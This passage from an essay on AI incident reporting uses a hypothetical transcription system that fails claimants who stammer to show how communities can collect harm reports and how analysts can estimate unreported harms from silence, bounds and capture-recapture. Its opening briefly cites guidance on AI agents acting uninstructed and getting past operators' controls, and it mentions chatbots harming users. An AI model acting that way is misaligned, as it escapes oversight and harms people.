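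The US federal government's voluntary scheme also concentrates on advanced models. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes guidance from October 2026 on reporting cases where an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and gets past its operator's controls. A transcription system that garbles stammered speech does not fit that description, because it is doing the task its operator set, but doing it badly. *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* (Matias and Zhang, 2026) argues that regulators should judge risk by a system's autonomy, tools and setting instead of the computing power behind it. Matias and Zhang also think the RAISE Act gives some parties reasons to avoid reporting, and they want infrastructure that makes reporting easier.

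### Aggregated individual reporting

A community that wants the harms it experiences on record will therefore have to collect reports itself or persuade someone else to do it. Dai and colleagues describe a design for this called *aggregated individual reporting*, in which individuals submit reports and an administrator combines them over time and acts on certain patterns.

Tying each report to one system is hard because a claimant with a refusal letter can't name the transcription software or its version. But she can give the date and the office, and the agency can look up the rest. The administrator also has to decide whose reports to accept. Claimants don't operate the software, so a scheme open only to its users would collect reports from clerks but not from the people who lose money. Dai and colleagues' design can also accept reports from friends and relatives, which would be useful when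 a chatbot has drawn someone into a delusion he doesn't recognize.

The contents of a report depend on the harm. In one example, about a bank's loan algorithm, the report contains only the applicant's demographic details and a claim of possible discrimination. At a hospital system that uses an AI scribe, software that drafts notes from medical appointments, clinicians send free-text comments, which the administrator can read alongside the draft and its edit history. For the benefits agency, a report should probably cover the interview date, what the claimant said, what the decision letter attributes to her, what she lost and whether she stammers.

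A short form is easier to complete, but leaving out personal details can hide who is at risk. Early in the COVID-19 vaccination campaign, doctors noticed cases of myocarditis, inflammation of the heart muscle, and discussed it as a side effect for patients in general. Later analysis of reports to the US vaccine system helped show that the raised risk was in younger men. This analysis was possible only because the reports included age and sex. Dai and colleagues argue that splitting the reports by demographic group from the start could have confirmed the risk to younger men sooner.

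An administrator can combine the reports by running a statistical test for a harm specified in advance, or by searching more loosely for themes. The hospital took the second approach, using software to group the clinicians' comments. One problem this revealed was that the scribe tended to make mistakes with medicines that patients must take on a schedule. A clinician who corrected one of these mistakes might have dismissed it as a slip.

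With a small population, the administrator may not need software for this, since someone can read six reports in an afternoon. If four of the six claimants say the system cut them off during a pause, the administrator has a specific fault to test for, even though six reports are too few for most statistical purposes.

Somebody must then act on the findings, and Dai and colleagues distinguish administrators by their relation to the system. A developer that runs its own scheme knows when it changed the model and can reverse a bad update, but it can also ignore the findings or keep them private. An organisation that uses the system, like the hospital, can warn its staff and press the supplier for a fix. An outside group knows little beyond what the reports contain and can't change the system directly, although it can go to the press or to court. For the stammering claimants, I expect a mixed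 arrangement to work best, at least in theory. The association would collect the reports, and the agency would agree beforehand to supply interview numbers and software versions and to investigate when the reports meet an agreed condition.

The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond, so individual customers get answers. But Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from analysing the complaints together, although academics who did so found worrying trends. In the vaccine reporting system, by contrast, one report rarely leads to anything, but an unusual number of similar reports about one vaccine starts an investigation.

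### Getting people to report

A well-designed reporting scheme can still receive no reports. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that people may find reporting too burdensome or never hear of the scheme. The potential gain from more reporting is large. The benefits agency wrongly refuses 40 claims a year from people who stammer, and the database is expected to include only one of these refusals. If 60% of the harmed claimants reported instead of 10%, and every report reached the database, it would include 24.

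One way to reach people is through an organisation they already turn to for help. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm to decide how many hours of home care disabled people would get. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32. Legal Aid of Arkansas heard from several people with sudden cuts, so its lawyers could compare cases, while each client knew only about their own. Legal Aid sued, and the Verge reported in 2018 that the software had handled cerebral palsy wrongly and given hundreds of people incorrect hours, mostly too few.

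Who receives the reports also matters. In 1975 the US Federal Aviation Administration set up a scheme for pilots to report safety problems, but pilots were wary of confessing mistakes to the body that could suspend their licences. NASA took over collecting the reports in 1976 as a neutral party and still does so. A benefits claimant may be similarly wary of complaining to the agency that decides her benefits.

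Reporting in the community's language takes more than a translated form. Some people will want to speak or sign their reports, and the person who receives them needs to understand local words for the harm. People who stammer need a way to report problems with speech recognition in writing or in person. A telephone hotline would be a poor choice for them, especially if it transcribed their calls with the same software.

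Active outreach means asking people whether something went wrong instead of waiting for them to complain. Australia's vaccine monitoring programme, AusVaxSafety, does this by text message a few days after vaccination. Suppose the stammering association contacts claimants and 500 reply. If they are typical of the group, about five will have lost a benefit because of a garbled transcript, compared with the four reports a passive form would bring in from all 4,000. The association also learns that about 495 people had no such problem, so it can estimate how common the problem is.

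It is better to ask a claimant whether the agency refused her claim and whether the letter misstated anything she said than to ask whether an AI system harmed her. She may not know what caused the refusal, so that question is better left to whoever checks the transcript.

Confidentiality is difficult when the group is small, because a date and a town may be enough to identify someone. NASA's staff remove names and other identifying details from pilots' reports before adding them to the database, but they can contact the pilot first if something is unclear. A community organisation can do something similar by keeping the full report and passing on only the month and region, but then nobody at the agency can find the recording. With the claimant's consent, the organisation could give the case number to only one named investigator. Members may also want a say in what the organisation shares,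 in line with the principles of data sovereignty.

People also need to hear what came of their reports. NASA publishes a monthly newsletter with lessons from pilots' reports. Dai and colleagues suggest contacting those who reported a problem as well as announcing changes publicly. In a group of 300, a few people who hear nothing back may convince everyone else that reporting is pointless.

### What people reported that other channels had missed

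Medicine has some of the best evidence that harmed people notice things professionals do not. Britain's Yellow Card scheme, which collects reports of suspected side effects, relied on health professionals until it opened to patients in 2005. Avery and colleagues (2011) compared two years of reports, 5,180 from patients and 20,949 from professionals. Patients described reactions in more detail and said more about the effect on their lives. By adding patients' reports to the professionals', the evaluation identified 47 serious reactions, suspected but not proven, that the official product information did not list. It also found that fewer than one in ten adults knew patients could report.

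The closest equivalents for algorithms collect data automatically. In 2020 and 2021, Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, studied YouTube's recommendations with a browser extension called RegretsReporter. About 37,000 people installed it, and volunteers in 91 countries reported 3,362 videos they regretted watching. YouTube had recommended 71% of them. The rate of regretted videos was 60% higher in countries where English is not a primary language. Outsiders had been unable to see such a pattern because YouTube shows each user different recommendations.

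Fewer than 5% of the people who installed the extension reported anything. Some presumably saw nothing they regretted, but the low rate suggests that people who have not volunteered would also report little. The gap between countries could also partly reflect different reporting habits. According to Dai and colleagues, YouTube responded publicly to the study but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result.

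FairFare, a tool that Calacci and colleagues built with a union of rideshare drivers in Colorado, had a clearer effect. It gathers drivers' trip records and estimates what share of each passenger's fare the platform keeps. The researchers collected records of more than 76,000 trips from 45 drivers over 18 months. Drivers had long suspected that the platforms were keeping too much, but a single driver's receipts could not show how the platforms treated drivers in general. Union organisers told the researchers that the results helped them pass a state transparency law in 2024.

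The FairFare figures are encouraging for small populations, since 45 drivers provided data on 76,000 trips without filling in a form for each one. This works only if each person uses the system often, which benefit claimants, for example, don't. The data are also weaker evidence than 76,000 trips drawn at random from all drivers would be, because trips by the same driver resemble each other and drivers who join a union's project may differ from the rest.

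None of these programmes measured the effect of outreach on the reporting rate in a small group harmed by AI. The reasons to use the community methods are their record elsewhere and the weakness of the alternatives.

### Objections to community reporting

Members of a stammering association may stammer more severely than other claimants, or be more confident about complaining, so their reports can't directly give the rate of harm among all claimants. But confirmed reports do set a minimum. If the association receives reports from 30 claimants and a check of the recordings confirms 24, then at least 24 of the 4,000 claimants, or 0.6%, lost a benefit through a garbled transcript. The association can also use the reports to decide what to look for in a random sample of interviews.

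Reports may also be mistaken or dishonest. Dai and colleagues mention "review bombing", in which a crowd floods a website with hostile reviews, and experiments in which some participants tried to game the system. Ten false reports would matter little among thousands but could outnumber the real ones from a small group. But when there are only 30 reports, an investigator can check every one. She needs the original recordings, so the agency must keep the audio once a complaint arrives. She should not work for the team that bought the software. Coordination alone is not a sign of dishonesty, because an association may have urged its members to report real problems. If a claimant blames the software for a clerk's mistake, the investigator can still record the mistake under a different cause.

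The burden on the community is a harder problem. In a small group, researchers, regulators and charities may all approach the same few people, usually without paying them. A scheme can reduce the work by using existing records, asking each person only once and paying the organisation that collects the reports. It should not start until someone has agreed to act on the results. Funding is still a problem, because Dai and colleagues point out that foundations fund many outside audits and that the groups running them often disappear, as did UberCheats, a browser extension for checking drivers' pay. It is also not obvious why people harmed by a system should find its faults for the company that sells it. Community reporting makes up for weak legal duties, which is a reason to strengthen those duties too.

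Publicity can increase reports even when the harm has not changed. In 2007 the maker of a thyroid hormone tablet sold in New Zealand changed its inactive ingredients. The national monitoring centre had received 14 reports about the drug in the previous 30 years, and it received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change. Tests found nothing wrong with the new tablets. *Thyroxine: anatomy of a health scare* (Faasse, Cundy and Petrie, 2009) traces much of the surge to media coverage.

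Outreach is meant to raise the number of reports, so an administrator should expect a jump. To interpret it, the administrator should record when each harm happened, when the person reported it and how she heard about the scheme. Suppose the association usually gets one report a quarter and receives nine after a radio programme, seven of them about interviews that took place before the broadcast. Those seven are older cases that the association would otherwise have missed, so the jump does not mean the system has become nine times worse. To find out whether the problem is growing, the association should count cases by the date of the interview.

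## What an absence of reports can show

A reporting scheme may receive no reports, which is evidence of safety if a harmful system would probably have produced some. An analyst can work out how probable such reports would have been. If the stammering association opens its form and a year passes without a complaint, the agency may conclude that the system works for people who stammer. That conclusion is sometimes correct, but Mengesha and colleagues list inferring an absence of harm from sparse data among four basic problems with raw incident counts.

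### The probability of silence

Suppose an agency in a smaller region uses the system to transcribe interviews with 2,000 claimants who stammer. It costs 1% of them a benefit, 5% of those people report it, and 10% of reports reach the database. The chance that any one claimant produces a recorded report is 0.01 × 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.00005. If claimants act independently, the chance that none of them does is 0.99995 multiplied by itself 2,000 times. For small probabilities, this product is almost exactly

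**probability of no recorded reports = exp(−expected recorded reports)**

where exp(−*x*) means the number *e*, about 2.718, raised to the power −*x*. The expected number of recorded reports is 2,000 × 0.00005 = 0.1, so the probability of silence is exp(−0.1), or 0.90. The system has harmed 20 people, and nine times out of ten the database holds no trace of it.

To find out how much the silence should change the analyst's mind, we need a prior belief. Suppose she starts with a 50% belief that the system harms 1% of the group and a 50% belief that it harms nobody, in which case silence is certain. Bayes' theorem gives her belief in the harm after she finds the database empty:

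**(0.5 × 0.905) ÷ (0.5 × 0.905 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.475**

Her belief has fallen from 50% to 47.5%, which is hardly a change at all.

In a group of two million with the same rates, the system would harm 20,000 people, 1,000 of them would report it, and 100 reports would reach the database. The probability of seeing no reports would be exp(−100), or about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, so their absence would be overwhelming evidence against the harm, provided the assumed rates were right. At these rates, a group needs about 60,000 members for the expected count to reach three and the probability of no reports to fall to 5%.

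A reporting rate of 5% is similar to figures from drug safety. *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany* cites a 2006 estimate that 5–10% of adverse reactions get reported. Severe reactions can also go unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study in which only 4% of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening skin reaction, reached the national monitoring programme. The reporting rate for a particular AI harm has to be estimated separately, for example from the overlap between lists of cases.

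The calculation above also overstates what an absence of reports can show, because it compares a harmful system with a perfect one. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) compares a higher harm rate with a lower one that might be acceptable. If 520 test prompts produce no harmful output, that result is 77% as probable at a harm rate of 0.1% as at 0.05%, so it barely helps distinguish the two rates. When the rates are 1% and 0.5%, the same result is only about 7% as probable at the higher rate, and it is stronger evidence than a single observed failure would be. For the 2,000 claimants, an empty database is 95% as probable at a harm rate of 1% as at 0.5%.

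### The rule of three

An analyst can estimate how high the harm rate could be without choosing a prior. The usual method is the *rule of three*: if none of *n* people suffered the harm, the upper 95% bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend it to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with a procedure, as long as *n* is above 30.

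The rule comes from finding the rate *p* at which a clean record would still occur 5% of the time. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives a *p* of roughly 2.996/*n*. *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, uses the exact formula to show that 299 clean trials put the failure rate below 1% with 95% confidence, and 2,995 put it below 0.1%.

For 2,000 claimants the bound is 0.15%, or three people. But this assumes that every harmed claimant would appear in the database. An empty database only limits the rate of *recorded* harm, so the analyst has to divide by the reporting and capture rates:

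**upper bound on the harm rate ≈ 3 ÷ (exposure × reporting rate × capture rate)**

With 5% reporting and 10% capture, the bound rises to 3 ÷ 10, or 30%. The empty database that seemed to limit the harm to three people is therefore compatible with 600 people harmed. In a group of fewer than 600, the formula gives a bound above 100%, so the system could harm every member and the database would still be empty more than 5% of the time.

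Counting uses instead of people can make the upper bound look tighter than it is. *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance* (2026) reports that an AI agent never broke a certain rule in 456 runs of 114 tasks. If the runs were independent, the upper bound on its violation rate would be 0.66%, but runs of the same task resemble each other, and counting each task once raises the bound to 2.6%. Likewise, 2,000 interviews with 500 claimants may provide little more information than 500 interviews would if the system garbles the same voices every time.

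The 30% bound is an upper limit on the harm rate, not an estimate of it. An agency that planned as if 30% of stammering claimants had lost a benefit might take investigators away from a group with a confirmed rate of 5%. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that conservative bounds can backfire in this way when people use them in later decisions, and recommends a prior that includes what is already known. It also warns that supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting results, as they do here. With no reports in the database, a uniform prior, which treats every harm rate from 0% to 100% as equally likely, gives an average harm rate of 10%. Jeffreys' prior, another standard choice, gives about 5%. The true rate in the example is 1%, and the two results differ only because the priors do.

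### Searching for harm and finding none

Vets have to decide when a country is free of a cattle disease, and ecologists when a species is absent from a site. Both count the effort that went into the search. According to Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), who reviewed the methods vets use to show that cattle are free of an infection, absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Vets instead choose a *design prevalence*, a low level of infection that they want to be able to detect, and calculate the chance of finding at least one case if the disease is present at that level:

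**detection probability = 1 − (1 − design prevalence × test sensitivity)ⁿ**

Here *n* is the number of animals tested and sensitivity is the chance that the test detects an infected animal. The design prevalence is partly a policy choice. *Evaluation of the cost-effectiveness of bovine brucellosis surveillance in a disease-free country* starts from a rule that at least 99.8% of herds must be free of the disease, then uses design prevalences of 0.1% and lower to leave a safety margin.

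By this measure, incident reports from the 2,000 claimants have a 9.5% probability of detecting a harm that occurs at a rate of 1%. Suppose an auditor instead compares 300 randomly chosen interviews with the recordings and spots 90% of wrongful refusals. Her probability of detecting the harm is about 93%. If she finds nothing, a 50% prior probability of the harm falls to about 6%.

Combining several weak searches can raise the chance of detecting a harm. *Demonstrating freedom from disease using multiple complex data sources* introduced *scenario trees*, which divide a population into branches with different chances of infection and detection, and are used to calculate a detection probability for each source of evidence. If a helpline would detect the harm 40% of the time and an advice centre 60%, and they fail independently, together they would detect it 76% of the time. But the claimants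 who avoid the helpline may avoid the advice centre too. *R-BED* advises against assuming independence without evidence. Without independence, the combined probability could be as low as 60%, the same as for the advice centre alone.

A search that finds no harm is also evidence only about the places searched. *Serosurveillance and participatory disease surveillance of Peste des Petits Ruminants* calculated the chance that Georgia and Armenia were free of a virus of sheep and goats, but it left out the districts nobody had sampled and limited its conclusion to the rest. Similarly, an audit of English-language interviews is no evidence about interviews in Welsh.

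The result also goes out of date, because a disease can come back. A software update can do the same to an AI system by introducing a fault. If an update has a 10% chance of doing so, the auditor's probability that the fault is present rises from 6% to nearly 16% the day the vendor installs it. Meletis and colleagues say the chance of reintroduction is almost impossible to estimate from data, so the 10% would have to be a judgement.

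Ecologists estimate detection probability from repeat visits. *Estimating Site Occupancy Rates When Detection Probabilities Are Less Than One* (2002) proposed a model that estimates the share of sites a species occupies while allowing for visits that miss it. If observers hear a frog at a pond on three nights out of six, the frog was presumably there on the other three, so those nights show how often observers miss it.

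In *Designing occupancy surveys and interpreting non-detection when observations are imperfect*, Wintle, Walshe and colleagues give the example of a species that a survey detects half the time when it is present. If the species is there, the chance that six surveys all miss it is 1.6%. The chance that it is there after six surveys have found nothing also depends on how common it is. That chance is 0.5% if the species lives at one in four comparable sites, and 4.6% if it lives at three in four. Confusing the two chances is a common mistake known as the inverse fallacy. For the same reason, an absence of reports from one group is less reassuring when a transcription system has already failed several similar groups than when it has no such history.

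The search method matters as well as the number of searches. Wintle and colleagues calculated that at the streams an Australian tree frog favours most, about nine night-time searches without a sighting would justify 95% confidence that the frog was absent. With automatic sound recorders, it would take 18 visits.

To interpret an absence of AI harm reports, an analyst would need a record of how many exposed people someone asked or checked, by what method and in which language, and how often that method detects a known case. Incident catalogues have no such record because their contributors mostly submit stories they happen to read. Checking the database every month for a year doesn't amount to twelve independent surveys, because mostly the same claimants stay silent each time.

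Uneven detection can bias estimates even in careful surveys. Rhinehart, Czarnecki and colleagues (2026), in *Addressing widespread detection heterogeneity in avian occupancy modeling using passive acoustic surveys*, simulated a landscape where birds occupied 80% of sites but were easy to detect at some and nearly impossible to detect at others. A basic model estimated occupancy at 52% with two visits per site and only 64% with ten. The estimates were too low because the model's detection rate came mainly from the easy sites. An analyst who takes a reporting rate from groups that complain a lot and applies it to a quiet group makes the same error, and will treat the quiet group's silence as stronger evidence of no harm than it is.

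### Harms that keep people quiet

Some harms prevent the victim from reporting them. A claimant who loses her benefit may then lose her phone, and a person whom a chatbot encouraged to kill himself may be dead. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026) examined 1,331 AI incidents involving children and found that every account came from a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform, and none from a child.

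Statisticians often assume that data are *missing at random*, which here would mean that whether a person's outcome is missing is unrelated to whether the system harmed her. Manski (2026) argues in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* that this assumption is rarely credible for data from passive observation. A bigger sample does not help, because it also contains more missing outcomes.

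Manski's alternative is to calculate the lowest and highest harm rates consistent with the data, assuming nothing about the people whose outcomes are missing. Suppose the association contacts all 2,000 claimants, 500 answer, and five of them have lost a benefit because of a garbled transcript. If none of the other 1,500 did, the harm rate is 5 in 2,000, or 0.25%. If all of them did, it is 1,505 in 2,000, or about 75%. The width of this range equals the share of people whose outcome is unknown. If nobody has contacted the claimants and the reporting rate could be anything, the range for an empty database is 0% to 100%.

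Such bounds were nearly useless early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Manski and Molinari (2020), in *Estimating the COVID-19 Infection Rate*, noted that Illinois had tested about 0.5% of its population by 6 April 2020, so the worst-case range for the share infected was more than 99 percentage points wide. They narrowed it by assuming that untested people were no more likely to be infected than tested people, which most people would accept as reasonable because doctors mostly tested people with symptoms. The resulting range, which also allowed for inaccurate tests, was still wide, at 0.1% to 51.7%.

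The matching assumption for the claimants is that non-respondents were no more likely to have lost a benefit than respondents. This would cut the range from 0.25–75% to 0.25–1%. It is plausible if people with a grievance are more willing to answer, but wrong if losing the benefit made claimants harder to reach. Stronger assumptions give more precise but less credible conclusions, a trade-off Manski calls the "law of decreasing credibility".

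An analyst who knows something about reporting, but not the exact rate, can put limits on the rate instead. *Bounding Infection Prevalence by Bounding Selectivity and Accuracy of Tests* (2020) took this approach to COVID-19, limiting how accurate the tests could be and how selectively people received them. Early in the pandemic, its range for the infection fatality rate excluded values as low as flu's. With an empty incident database, the analyst can likewise use the lowest defensible reporting and capture rates. If the analyst can show that at least 5% of harmed claimants report and at least 10% of reports arrive, the 30% bound holds even though the true rates remain unknown.

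### If the assumed rates are wrong

The conclusion depends heavily on the rates the analyst assumes. The table shows what the same empty database would mean for the 2,000 claimants.

| Reporting rate | Capture rate | Probability of silence if 1% are harmed | Belief in that harm, starting from 50% | Upper 95% bound on harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | about 0% | about 0% | 0.15% |
| 50% | 50% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.6% |
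| 30% | 50% | 5% | 5% | 1% |
| 10% | 25% | 61% | 38% | 6% |
| 5% | 10% | 90% | 47.5% | 30% |
| 1% | 10% | 98% | 49.5% | none |

An analyst who assumes rates of 30% and 50% when the true rates are 5% and 10% will report a bound of 1% instead of 30%. Rates from one setting also may not apply in another. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 AI incidents, notes that media-based databases over-represent large, English-speaking AI companies. A capture rate based on stories about ChatGPT would probably be far too high for a regional supplier of transcription software.

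In the group of two million, silence was overwhelming evidence against the harm only because the analyst was certain that the reporting channel worked. Suppose she allows a 2% chance that the database cannot register this group's reports, perhaps because its software cannot read their language. Silence then has a probability of at least 2% even if the harm is real, and her belief in the harm can't fall below about 2%, however many people are exposed.

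The exponential formula also fails when reports arrive together. The 100 expected reports might come from a one-in-ten chance that a newspaper investigates and brings in 1,000. The average is the same, but the database would stay empty 90% of the time, as it does for the group of 2,000. This clustering is arguably more realistic for catalogues that rely on the press.

Before treating an absence of reports as evidence that a harm is absent, the analyst can check whether the group reports anything else. If the database holds forty complaints from stammering claimants about late payments and none about garbled transcripts, the reporting channel evidently works for them, at least for harms they can recognise. If it holds no complaints from them on any subject, the more likely explanation is that their reports are not getting through.

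## Estimating how many harms go unreported

Four reports from stammering claimants imply 40 harmed people if one in ten of those harmed files a report, and 400 if one in a hundred does. Analysts can estimate the reporting rate instead of guessing it, but the methods need different kinds of data, and most work poorly with only a few cases.

### Comparing two lists

*Capture-recapture* uses lists of incidents to estimate the total number of incidents, the same way biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake. The biologists catch some fish, mark them, put them back and later catch some more. If a tenth of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish in the lake.

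Suppose the stammering association has confirmed 12 wrongful refusals in one year, a legal advice centre has confirmed eight, and four cases are on both lists. The association therefore found half of the advice centre's cases. If it also found half of all cases, its 12 are half the total, and there were 24:

**estimated total = first list × second list ÷ overlap = 12 × 8 ÷ 4 = 24**

Together the lists name 16 different claimants, so about eight more lost a benefit without appearing on either.

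The answer depends heavily on the overlap, which is a very small number here. If the lists shared one case instead of four, the estimate would be 96, and if they shared none, the formula would divide by zero. It also tends to overestimate when the overlap is small. The usual remedy is Chapman's correction, which adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end:

**(12 + 1) × (8 + 1) ÷ (4 + 1) − 1 = 22.4**

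| Cases on both lists | Claimants named | Simple estimate | Chapman's correction | 95% interval for the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 24 | 22 | 16 to 70 |
| 1 | 19 | 96 | 57 or 58 | 26 to about 3,800 |
| 0 | 20 | none | 116 | 37 upwards |

The correction reduces the bias, but it can't make up for the lack of data. The intervals are valid only if the method's assumptions hold.

One assumption is that both lists cover the same group, harm and period. Another is that the analyst has matched the cases correctly, which is difficult if the association has removed names and dates to protect its members. If she misses one of the four matches, the simple estimate rises from 24 to 32. If she treats two different claimants as the same person, it falls to 19.

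The lists must also be independent, meaning that being on one doesn't change a case's chance of being on the other. If the association refers its members to the advice centre, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. The opposite happens if the advice centre turns away people whom the association is already helping. Differences between claimants can also make the estimate too low. For example, confident people may contact both organisations and shy people neither, which increases the overlap.

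### Lists that depend on the same sources

AI incident catalogues badly violate the independence assumption. The AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor draw mainly on news and trade media, and Richards and colleagues note that a third large catalogue, the AIAAIC Repository, does too. All three are therefore likely to include a widely covered story and to miss a harm that no outlet covers.

Suppose an AI system harms 100 people, journalists write about 20 of them, and two catalogues each record a random half of those 20. Each catalogue has ten cases, and on average they share five, so the estimated total is 10 × 10 ÷ 5 = 20. That is the correct number of cases in the news. The other 80 people could not have entered either catalogue, so comparing the two lists cannot reveal them, even with a third news-based catalogue added.

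As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a capture-recapture estimate for AI incidents. *Whose Risks Count?* did some of the groundwork by matching records across the three catalogues, which left 9,001 separate incidents since 2016. An estimate based on the overlaps in such a dataset would mostly measure how many incidents were newsworthy. Companies' own disclosures could in principle provide a more independent list, but the companies involved had reported fewer than 2% of the 1,901 incidents that the study could compare with their US securities filings.

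The closest existing estimates multiply usage by a failure rate, as Mengesha and colleagues did for chatbots and self-harm. Tech Policy Press' *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance* describes a project to estimate rates of harm and the scale of deployment across types of AI incidents. Incident lists may also improve. The OECD is developing an open submission process and plans to add court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities, some of which will involve cases no journalist covered.

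Capture-recapture can allow for some dependence between lists if there are more lists and many more cases. Zens and Sigman (2026), in *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route*, used it to estimate how many deaths at sea are not recorded in the Missing Migrants Project, a database run by the UN's migration agency. From 2014 to 2025 the project recorded 1,562 deadly incidents in which 25,712 people died or went missing. Each entry names its sources, which Zens and Sigman sorted into four lists: international organisations, governments, charities and the media.

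The model sorts incidents into hidden types, each with its own typical death toll and its own chance of reaching each of the four lists. It assumes that the lists are independent within each type, but not across all incidents. One type might be sinkings of small boats far from European rescuers.

The model estimates, with 95% probability, that the true totals are 2,170–2,952 incidents and 31,922–41,413 deaths. If so, the database contains 53–72% of the incidents and 62–81% of the deaths. It covers deaths better because smaller incidents are more likely to be missing. The estimated chance that an incident is in the database is slightly above 60% for one with few deaths and about 75% for a large one. A simpler model that treated the lists as independent usually gave totals in the lower part of these ranges, as expected if the lists tend to include the same incidents.

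Zens and Sigman warn that the method relies on untestable assumptions, and that if the lists still tend to overlap, their estimated totals would be too low. All four lists also come from one database, whose staff may not have recorded every source for every incident. If a boat sinks without survivors or witnesses, and nobody knows it set out, no list can include it.

Even 1,562 incidents were barely enough for the more detailed versions of the model. When Zens and Sigman split the government list in two, some combinations of lists had only one or two incidents, and the upper limit for deaths rose to 45,075. With four lists, a known case can fall into any of 15 combinations, so the 16 known cases among stammering claimants would average about one per combination.

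### Separating reporting from harm with one list

Many small groups have at most one list of reported harms, but some lists include details that help distinguish a low reporting rate from a low rate of harm.

One such detail is repeat reports of the same problem. New Yorkers report fallen trees and similar problems to the city's 311 service, and several people often report the same tree. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, use the first report only as proof that the problem exists. The reports that follow, up to the city's first inspection or repair, show how quickly people report a problem of that kind:

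**reporting speed = further reports ÷ time observed after the first report**

Suppose the city observes 50 damaged trees for ten days each after the first report and receives 25 more reports. That is 25 reports in 500 days of observation, or one every 20 days per tree. If people report independently and at a steady rate, the first report also takes 20 days on average. A problem that lasts 20 days then has a 37% chance, or exp(−1), of going unreported.

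Liu and colleagues applied the method to 223,416 requests about street trees. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as fast as others, even after the researchers allowed for the type and severity of the problem. A typical hazardous tree took 2.2 days to come to the city's attention in Manhattan and 4.3 days in Queens. Neighbourhoods with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population tended to report faster.

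The researchers could check their estimates against a tropical storm in August 2020, because they knew roughly when the damage had happened. When they grouped incidents by predicted delay, the average predicted and actual delays had a correlation of 0.88. For individual incidents the correlation was only 0.20, so the method is much better at comparing types of incident than at estimating the delay for a particular one.

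Liu and colleagues say the method doesn't easily handle private incidents, such as bed bugs in a flat. A wrongful benefit refusal is private in this sense, since normally only one person can report it. The method might work for a fault that many people meet separately, such as a software version that cuts speakers off when they pause. Even then, a group of only 300 people would produce reports slowly, however willing they were to complain.

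A second clue is location. *A Bayesian Spatial Model to Correct Under-Reporting in Urban Crowdsourcing* (Agostini, Pierson and Garg, 2023) studies street flooding in New York, where a flooded area usually has flooded neighbours. If people report floods in all the districts around one with no reports, that district probably flooded too. The model jointly estimates the chance that each district flooded and the chance that someone would report a flood there, which can depend on features such as income and race. It assumes that nobody reports a flood that didn't happen.

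Across three storms combined, estimated reporting rates were on average 24% higher for white residents than for Black residents, 18% higher than for Hispanic residents and 12% higher than for Asian residents. These figures average the rates of the districts where each group lives, so they don't show that a white resident is more likely to report than a Black neighbour.

The real data support only part of the model. For Hurricane Ida in 2021, the researchers used reports from roughly the first four hours to predict which districts would report later. Their model ranked a district that later reported above one that did not 68% of the time, compared with 63–65% for methods that ignored under-reporting. But a version that assumed the same reporting rate everywhere did equally well on this measure, so the demographic differences are less certain than the general finding that many flooded districts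 sent no reports. Nobody had a full record of the floods to check either finding against.

Reporting habits also seem to depend on the problem. Areas with more homeowners were more likely to report floods, while in Liu and colleagues' study areas with more renters reported tree problems faster. The two analyses adjusted for different things, but the contrast suggests that a reporting rate for one kind of harm may not apply to another.

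For an AI system, the "neighbours" could be offices that use the same software. If nine offices report garbled transcripts and the tenth reports none, the tenth probably has the fault too. This inference fails when a harm is specific to the group. For example, how often fluent speakers complain is weak evidence about a fault that affects only people who stammer.

### Learning from confirmed and unlabelled cases

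Sometimes an organisation has detailed records on everybody but has confirmed the harm in only some of them. The remaining records are *unlabelled*, because they include both people who were unharmed and people whose harm nobody recorded. Shanmugam, Hou and Pierson (2024), in *Quantifying disparities in intimate partner violence*, use such records to compare groups. In their case, each record is a woman's visit to a US emergency department, and doctors correctly diagnose only an estimated quarter of partner-violence cases. The method separates two probabilities:

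**chance of a recorded diagnosis = chance of violence given the symptoms × chance that doctors diagnose a true case**

The method assumes that recorded cases are real and that, within each group, every true case is equally likely to get a diagnosis. It also assumes that the same symptoms indicate the same chance of violence in every group. Under these assumptions, if women in two groups have the same symptoms but different diagnosis rates, the group with the lower rate must have a smaller share of its true cases diagnosed.

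The benefits agency could apply this reasoning to its transcripts. Suppose wrongful refusals happen only when a transcript has long gaps, and that 60% of claimants who stammer have such transcripts, compared with 10% of other claimants. Among claimants with long gaps, 1% of those who stammer and 4% of the others have a confirmed complaint. If long gaps are equally likely to lead to a wrongful refusal in both groups, claimants who stammer must be reporting these refusals a quarter as often as the others. Across all claimants, confirmed complaints are 1.5 times as common among those who stammer (0.6% against 0.4%), but wrongful refusals are six times as common.

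This method gives the ratio between groups but not the number of people harmed, because the same confirmed complaints could result from very different rates of harm. If all the other claimants who lose a benefit complain, 4% of gaps lead to a loss, and the system harms 2.4% of claimants who stammer. If only one in ten complains, 40% of gaps lead to a loss, and the system harms 24% of claimants who stammer.

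Shanmugam and colleagues estimated that partner violence was 2.44 times as common among patients on Medicaid, public insurance for people with low incomes, as among other patients. It was also more common in poorer areas. The uncorrected diagnoses showed no consistent relationship with income, which suggests that doctors miss more cases among poorer women.

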